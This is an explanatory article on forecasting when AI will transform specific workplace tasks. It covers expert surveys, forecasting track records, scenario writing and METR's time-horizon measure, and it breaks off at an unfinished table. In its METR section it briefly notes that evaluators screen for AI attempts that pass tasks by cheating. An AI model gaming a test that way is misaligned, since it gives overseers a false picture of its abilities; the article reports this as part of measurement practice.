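# Why it is hard to forecast when AI will transform a given task in an organisation, and how to plan without knowing

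## What does it mean to forecast when AI will transform a task?

A forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform a task is an estimate of when AI systems will lastingly change how people do one piece of work, such as reading an X-ray or deciding an insurance claim. People who run hospitals, courts, firms and public agencies want such estimates because they hire staff, sign software contracts and write rules years ahead. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the future of their field since at least 2009, but most questions concern general milestones, such as when machines will be able to do everything people can do, and an organisation needs a narrower answer. AI has also often gained abilities sooner than forecasters expected, while many predicted changes in workplaces came late or took another form.

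Forecasting is hard partly because the question is ambiguous. "When will AI do this work?" can mean when AI gets a good result in a laboratory, when an office uses it daily, or when the office no longer needs the people who used to do the work. These events may be years or decades apart.

### From a test result to changed work

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Many economists who study automation reason about tasks because a machine can take over part of a person's work and leave the rest. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, sorts tasks by the knowledge they require, the clarity of their goal, their dependence on other tasks and the context a worker needs. It counts a task as complex if it is demanding on at least three of these four.

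A city office might decide 4,000 applications for building permits a year. For each one, an official checks that the file is complete, compares the drawings with the zoning plan and the building code, consults the fire service where the rules require it, decides, and writes reasons that would stand up in court. This one job includes at least five tasks. Checking the file for missing pages is simple, but deciding whether a protected house beside a stream may have an extra storey is complex, because the rules conflict, other departments have a say and the official has to know the street.

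AI will transform this work only if several conditions are met. One is capability, meaning what the system can do under test conditions at a stated success rate. Suppose a supplier tests its system on 200 old files, all closed, scanned and complete, and it reaches the same decision as the officials in 180 of them. The office then knows that the system matches the officials' decisions 90% of the time on files like those.

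Reliability is how often the system gets the task right in real use, including on unusual cases. Some new applications will have hand-drawn plans or fall under rules that changed last month, so the rate may well drop. Even if it holds at 90%, the system will make 400 wrong decisions a year on 4,000 applications, and the average doesn't show which applications those are. This matters because wrongly refusing a garden shed does less harm than approving a staircase that cannot serve as a fire escape.

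Cost comes next, and much of it is the cost of checking. Say an official needs *w* minutes to write a decision from scratch and *c* minutes to check an AI draft, and a share *p* of the drafts are right. A wrong draft costs the checking time plus the full writing time, so the average decision takes *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* minutes. That beats *w* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*w*. With 60 minutes for writing and 20 for checking, drafts save time once more than one in three is right. If checking takes 50 minutes, because the official has to reopen every drawing, more than five in six must be right, and a system at 80% slows the office down. (The sum leaves out the price of the software and assumes that the official catches every error.)

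The office must also be allowed and able to use the system. A statute may require a named official to sign, the software has to connect to the land register, and somebody has to answer appeals. Adoption means that the office regularly uses the system in its work, beyond a trial. Transformation is a lasting change in who or what does the task, how it is done or how many people it needs. If officials glance at AI drafts and then work as before, the office has adopted AI but the task has changed little.

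Transforming a task depends on five conditions: capability, reliability, cost, adoption and reorganised work. They need not be met in that order. An office can adopt a system before anyone knows how reliable it is, and a legislature can permit automated decisions long before a system can make them. The task is transformed only when the last condition is met. If a forecaster gives each condition an 80% chance of being met by 2030, provided those listed before it are met, the chance of meeting all five by then is about 33%.

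Many published estimates cover only the start of this chain. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that economists' measures of how "exposed" each occupation is to AI rate how feasible it is to automate tasks, but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide how likely and how fast adoption is. Four researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, divide the path into three broader stages, in which a capability exists, is deployed and transforms society. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that computer scientists typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast economic change. An expert who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level across most kinds of work) by 2030 and one who expects no major effect on labour until 2045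 may therefore both be right.

### Four readings of "AI does permits"

Suppose a consultant tells the mayor that AI will do permits by 2029. This forecast could mean at least four things, and a different event would determine whether each was correct.

| Reading | What officials still do | Event that fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the decision | Check, correct and sign every one | Most decision letters in a month begin as an AI draft |
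| AI decides easy cases | Decide the rest and hear objections | Most permits for sheds and fences go out before any official has read the file |
| AI decides all cases | Audit samples and hear objections | No official makes a first decision on any application |
| The city redesigns the office | Mostly new work, such as inspecting sites | Architects' software checks plans against the code during design, and the old queue closes |

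Drafting can start with a fairly unreliable system, since a person reads every draft. Letting AI decide easy cases requires a change in the law in many places. It also requires a dependable way of telling easy cases from hard ones, because nobody will check a hard case that is misclassified as easy. Letting AI decide all cases requires it to handle rare and awkward files reliably too. A redesign may need no better AI than drafting does, but it needs a council willing to pay for it and architects willing to use the new system. It could therefore come before AI decides the hard cases, or without AI ever deciding them.

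The mayor would also act differently on each reading. If AI does the drafting, the present officials need training to check its output. If AI takes the easy cases, the office needs fewer juniors and loses the files they learn from. The consultant could usefully answer a question such as whether, by the end of 2029, this office will issue at least half of its shed and fence permits before an official has read the file.

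### How much the wording moves the answer

Large surveys of AI researchers show how much forecasts can depend on the way a question is framed. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the survey's questions that seem nearly the same. One was when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when they could do so for every occupation. Both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

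The answers were 69 years apart. The table shows, for each survey round, the year the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. The organisers assigned questions at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025) explains, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap also appeared among the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

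Taken literally, the two answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would take another lifetime to automate. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the answers differ, but the preprint of their paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) discusses some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop staff and AI researchers, and concrete cases may bring obstacles to mind. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. This last possibility should worry the mayor most, because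 it would mean that even specialists slip from forecasting capability to forecasting adoption when a word changes. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

The question format also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates. For machines that can do every task, people who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which format yields better forecasts, so the organisers weighted them equally. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw data and shows the same pattern for occupations. The median respondent who named a year put a 50% chance 70 years away, while the median respondent who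 gave a probability saw only a 10% chance within 50 years.

The forecasts also changed over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, about fourteen months apart, the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. In the six years before them, the date for tasks had moved by one year. The organisers also drew respondents from six venues in 2023 instead of two, though respondents from the original two held similar views to the rest. These older figures are useful evidence of how experts answer such questions, but a poor guide to what experts would say today.

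Other surveys use different thresholds. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, and told respondents to ignore tasks that law or custom reserves for humans. In the permit office, that instruction could exclude signing the decision, which may be what the mayor is asking about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI Impacts required machines to be cheaper than people, so a system that costs three times an official's wage can pass the institute's cost test but fail that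 of AI Impacts.

Forecasts also depend on who answers. Participants in a forecasting exercise run by a group that studies AI timelines gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That question leaves out physical work and was answered by a different group of people, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the people.

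### Medians, intervals and calibration

One person's median date for an event is the date by which that person thinks it as likely as not to have happened. A group's median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are ordered from earliest to latest. Grace and colleagues got the year 2047 in the AI Impacts survey by fitting a probability curve to each respondent's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average crossed 50%. The result is neither kind of median, although news reports could easily present it as what "the median expert" believes.

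An interval is a range of dates with the probability that the event falls inside it. Adamczewski estimates that the curve that crosses 50% in 2047 crosses 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. The same forecast can be given as "2047" or as "a 60% chance of some time between 2031 and 2110", and a person deciding on a ten-year software contract would read the two very differently. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve rather than reducing the survey to one year.

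Some median dates assume that the event will happen. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts whether most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we treat these figures as one person's forecast, the overall chance is about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, so the point of even odds falls between those dates rather than in 2050.

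Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% probability and about seventy of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. A weather service collects them every day, but a question such as when AI will decide all building permits will have only one outcome per city, perhaps decades away. A good record of forecasting next year's test scores may not carry over to such questions.

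### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The permit office can trust some probabilities more than others. If it randomly picks one in twenty AI decisions for a human audit, each decision has a 5% chance of being picked. This is called risk, because the odds are known. The number of applications next year is uncertain in the ordinary sense. An official with ten years of records can estimate it and give a range, and a colleague with the same records would reach a similar estimate.

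Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Forecasting when AI will decide all of a city's permits is a good example. One adviser extrapolates from test scores, another from how long the city took to accept electronic signatures, and no past cases show whose method works. The advisers may also disagree about whether applicants are better served by a quick decision from a machine or a slow one from a person.

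The expert surveys show the same disagreement about odds. When Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. Answers about the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so few respondents gave an estimate close to the average. Better definitions would narrow these gaps but probably not close them. Sarma and colleagues note that substantial disagreement remains when people share definitions and information, even if they have similar training and work in the same organisation. AI Impacts advises readers to treat its results as rough estimates.

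An organisation facing deep uncertainty can still compare how its plans would fare in several futures. It can also break the question into parts, because some links in the chain are easier to learn about than others. The permit office can time its officials for a month to learn how long it takes to check a draft, and it can ask the city's lawyers whether the present statute allows an automated decision on a fence. Neither method can show how well AI will handle the protected house beside the stream in 2032.

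## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Early AI researchers expected too much too soon. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still far from it. Later forecasters tended to push back the date for human-level AI as time passed. Sarma and colleagues mention a historical tendency to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead. The essayist Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, describes a similar rule of thumb called Platt's Law, which puts it always about thirty years away. Forecasts from the last ten years are easier to grade because many of them give a date or a probability for a specific result.

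### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

When AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, it also asked when AI would reach 32 concrete milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023. Of the median dates he could grade, six were too early and six were too late. The researchers had expected AI to write school essays in 2023, which is about when it did. AI missed only one milestone that they had been 90% sure of, which was beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds.

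AI Impacts repeated the questions with 740 researchers in the summer of 2022, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came before the median forecast date and none came after it. Some of the nine had happened before the survey began. For example, AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and reached five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

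The count of nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the failure a little. The earliest median date for any milestone in the 2022 survey was 2024, so none could have come late by 2023. Any early check of long-range forecasts has this problem, because it can catch events that came sooner than forecast but not those that will come later. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the date by which respondents gave them even a 10% chance of arriving. A well-calibrated group should expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early, but eight did.

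Alexander suspects that respondents in both 2016 and 2022 were mostly expressing how hard a task sounded. Both times, they put tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away. That happened to be about right in 2016, but by 2022 many of those tasks were months away or already done. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept it the same number of years away.

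The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. The correlation between their predicted order and the actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2. An organisation would have learned almost nothing from this panel about which of its tasks AI would master first.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

One possible remedy is to ask people who are good at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments on world politics. By 2025 the answers to 38 of their 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to four AI results that came true.

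| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted at least thirty times the amount of carbon dioxide that machines actually removed from the air. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, "nothing changes" and "the present trend continues". The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate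 than the typical member's, but no more accurate than the trend rule.

The institute's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in summer 2025. It questions the same people every month so that researchers can see who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. The panel has more than 330 experts (computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists) and 60 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). The institute also polls members of the public, 1,022 of whom answered the second round (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

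Several of the panel's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has published some of the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and in its report on AGI timelines. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, scored the panel's forecasts on others, along with his own. His article, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers about 18 months.

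| Question | Forecast | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
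| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

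Every result in the table has passed its forecast or is well on the way to doing so, but some of the gaps are less certain than they look, including the one for LiveCodeBench Pro. PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims* reported that the best models solved none of this benchmark's hard problems when researchers released it in June 2025. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set behind the 33% had only 15 problems. The median expert had therefore predicted about two solved problems for 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems if he used the same set. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure, but a difference of only three problems greatly changes the size of their error.

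Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Low scores have tended to multiply each year rather than rise by a fixed amount, so if a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, the better guess for the next year is 8% rather than 6%, and 16% the year after.

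According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic. What they said would arrive in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Reports of a panel's forecasts can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented panellists' answers as the odds of rapid AI progress, when the question had asked them to predict how the panel would later judge that progress. The institute corrected the text after readers noticed the discrepancy.

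### The surprise in mathematics

Forecasters missed by the widest margin in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of the rank of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one. In September 2026, about 28 years ahead of the estimate, AI seems to have solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other long-standing problems.

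In 2016, researchers expected that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022, they expected it in 2037. Over the same six years, they moved their dates for most other milestones later.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panellists how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. LEAP also published a summary of the panellists' written reasons, which shows what the doubters had assumed.

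Many of them thought that solving hard exercises and making discoveries were different abilities. One mathematician wrote that Olympiad problems can be solved with known techniques in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Todd, who gave only a 7% chance by December 2027, says he too expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new insights. The forecasters who gave high odds pointed out that mathematics has a clear structure and that proofs can be checked. They expected ordinary improvements to existing models to be enough, while doubters often thought AI would need an entirely new design.

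Doubters also reasoned from people's past progress on the problems. People had solved one of the seven in 25 years, and most of the problems were much older than the prize. That record is a sensible starting point for a forecast if the same kind of effort continues, but it is weak evidence of how a new kind of solver will perform.

Forecasters also disagreed about whom to believe. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind suggested that a solution might be 12 to 18 months away. Forecasters with high estimates treated this as strong evidence, while those with low estimates rarely mentioned it or dismissed it as a company talking up its work. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advance in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

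Part of the apparent error comes from the rules of the question. LEAP counts a problem as solved when the Clay institute accepts the solution, which happens at least two years after publication. The superforecaster Dan Mayland noticed this, according to an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A solution from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% will almost certainly score well. But it would have badly misled a research director who read it as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability by 2027. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, requires a system that works independently and a peer-reviewed article. Its 17 forecasters had a median of late 2035.

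The 20% chance given for 2030 was also not absurd, since events with a one-in-five chance often happen. The estimate of 2054 is much harder to defend, because it came from people in the field and implied that decades of work remained.

### Scenarios such as AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story, with dated episodes describing how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted for 2025. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75% using newer data. A year of progress in the story would take about 18 months at the first pace and 16 months at the second.

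Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions before averaging them. Counting each 2025 prediction separately gives an average of 75%, but they consider this a worse guide. Accuracy also varied between predictions. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the largest company in the story was earning $38 billion.

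The scenario looks less accurate when compared with work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on how long a research task their systems could complete in practice. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as those OpenAI reported and 114 times as long as Google's. Yet in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete in a standard test was growing at almost exactly the pace of their central model. The two comparisons cover different months and different kinds of work, so neither refutes the other, but they show that a forecaster can predict test results accurately and still be far off about the work the test is meant to represent.

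Forecasts about politics and society were less accurate than those about technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed *AI 2027* and *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote alone in 2021. The older scenario correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves, then agents that carry out tasks. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions. The split didn't happen, and Kokotajlo says that the propaganda fell short of the forecast. *AI 2027* predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Nardo argues that the technology forecasts did well because they followed steady growth curves, and that no such curve exists for what a government will do.

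### Which tasks would come first

Economists have mostly tried to forecast which work AI will affect, and have said less about when. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated how susceptible 702 occupations were to automation by computers. They reasoned that a computer can do what a programmer can describe in rules, so machines would do best at problems where success can be measured precisely. They put 47% of American employment at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two.

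*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), published by the AI research institute Epoch AI, criticises this whole approach. It argues that economists keep imagining a better version of the AI of their day. Frey and Osborne had in mind systems that follow rules written by programmers, but soon afterwards systems were learning from examples instead. Around 2018 economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, and then systems appeared that write and draw. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, leaves out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation.

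Frey and Osborne were still partly right that measurable success helps AI, though for a reason they did not give. When success can be measured, developers can train a system by rewarding correct results. AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming in this way.

After ChatGPT, economists began scoring how exposed each occupation is to language models. Erdil shows how such scores turn into a forecast. One study implied that language models could affect about 20% of American tasks, measured by wages. Another found that automation would pay for itself in 23% of the cases where it was feasible. Multiplying these shares gives 4.6% of tasks. If each of these becomes 15% cheaper, output per unit of cost on them rises by about 17.6%, and the economy gains roughly 0.8%. The economist Daron Acemoglu used similar reasoning to arrive at 0.7% over ten years. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes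 that the list of feasible tasks stays fixed for a decade, and Erdil expects AI to learn many tasks it cannot do at all today.

Erdil suggests instead judging a task by how hard it is in itself. Evolution had a very long time to give people efficient ways of seeing and moving, but very little time to make them good at science. A scientist's reasoning may therefore be easier for a machine to match than a cleaner's physical skill, provided there are enough data to learn from. The exposure study behind the 20% had treated scientific skill as a sign that a job would resist language models. The events in mathematics 18 months later support Erdil on this point, as does the fact that robots could not fold laundry as well as people when Alexander wrote. The method is less useful for predicting dates. Erdil's own rough calculation gave at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which leaves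 most of the probability not assigned to any date.

It is too early to judge how well exposure scores forecast employment, and the evidence so far is mixed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that well-paid occupations rank as highly exposed across the various scores. On online freelancing platforms, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%, as the scores suggest. American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of junior staff by 13%, but in Denmark the effects were below 1%. The same exposure can therefore lead to quite different results in different places, and the scores can't be used to predict which.

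### Is capability underestimated and social change overestimated?

This is a popular reading of the record. A survey of 421 forecasters provides a fair test, since it covered both sides over the same year. Most of them heard about it from the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and they made their forecasts around the start of 2025. The results are in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

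| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

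The table does not fit the popular reading well. The forecasters did well on capability overall, but were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue, which is a social effect of a kind, by almost half. Public concern is the only row where they clearly overestimated a social effect, with a forecast more than three times the actual figure. LEAP's panellists also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees that little has happened.

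More narrowly, forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do and what customers will pay for it, and to overestimate how quickly voters, governments and the wider culture will react. An organisation should be careful about applying even this pattern to its own plans. A hospital's decision to restructure a department, for example, is partly like a purchase and partly like a political decision, and the record does not show which it will resemble more.

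The choice of forecasters also matters. Half of the 421 forecasters expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Unsurprisingly, the group came closer on benchmarks than the broader panels did. But within the group, those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the next year than those who expected them later.

The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Researchers often ask about new benchmarks on which AI still scores close to zero, which leaves far more room to guess too low than too high. Collections of famous predictions can instead suggest that forecasts overestimate AI. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI", had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed.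 Three of these were promises by company leaders for 2025, including one that AI would write 90% of code, and the fourth was a well-known claim about radiologists.

Many of the misses also have the same cause, so they amount to fewer separate errors than they seem to. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the domain experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four coming true. But better language models helped with all of them. If one development had decided all four, the chance could have been as high as 8.6%, or about 1 in 12. The experts were probably still too cautious, but one shared surprise is much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than four separate ones.

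Finally, most of this record covers only a few years, and judgments about whether forecasts were too high or too low have changed within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but well short of the fast scenario that had seemed plausible. By March 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the forecaster Cotra (2026) had retracted predictions made in January as too low. A forecaster who corrected for the latest error each time would have adjusted in the wrong direction at least once.

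Very few of the graded questions concern a particular task in everyday use. One LEAP question about such a task is still open. It asks what share of American ride-hailing trips will be driverless in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert forecast 7.3%. Mayland forecast 2.2%, assuming that the share would double every year because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city.

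## Can a trend in test results date the automation of a given task?

Mayland's forecast for driverless rides extends a recent growth rate. An organisation could do the same for its own work if it had a measure of AI ability that rose steadily and was meaningful for office work. The best candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that pace continued for five more years, AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a skilled person a month.

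A planner can use this trend to estimate when AI will be able to do a task, by finding out how long the task takes a person and counting the doublings needed to reach that length. The method gives a usable range of dates for well-defined software work, but for most other work the range covers several years. It also dates only the capability, which is the first of the five conditions for transforming a task.

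### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing people on a suite of tasks. Until late 2026, the suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are professionals with about five years of experience, who work as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, not the ordinary average of two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

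Next, the AI system attempts every task several times on its own. Each attempt passes or fails, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating.

METR then fits a curve that links the system's success rate to the human time. In a technical note from March 2026, METR gives a formula that amounts to this:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log *h* − log *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *p* is the chance that the system succeeds. METR chooses *h* and *β* for each system to fit its results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds of success.

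The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, which the curve reaches at a task length of *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). If the slope *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a flatter slope of 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

Finally, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR fits the curves without using these dates, so the steady growth on the plot is a finding, not an assumption of the method.

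A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not the AI, which usually finishes several times faster. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task in the test is one that would take a new hire two hours. An official who knows the files may need less time.

Even near a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The permit office therefore can't determine from the horizon alone which of these groups a particular two-hour task belongs to.

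### From 12 hours to 160

In January 2026 Cotra forecast how long the horizon would be at the end of the year. The best system measured by then was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Since growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

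Weeks later METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after its predecessor. METR estimated the new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data could not rule out that AI had already passed Cotra's 80th percentile for December. The suite had only 19 tasks that should take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. When retracting the forecast in March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

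Suppose the permit office wants software that checks building plans against the city's code, and a skilled developer would need 160 hours, or four working weeks, to write it. Going from 12 hours to 160 is about a 13-fold increase, or about 3.7 doublings. That would take about 26 months at the pace since 2019, one doubling every seven months, or about 13 months at the pace reported in November 2026, one every 3.6 months. Using the ends of the confidence interval widens the range further.

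| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
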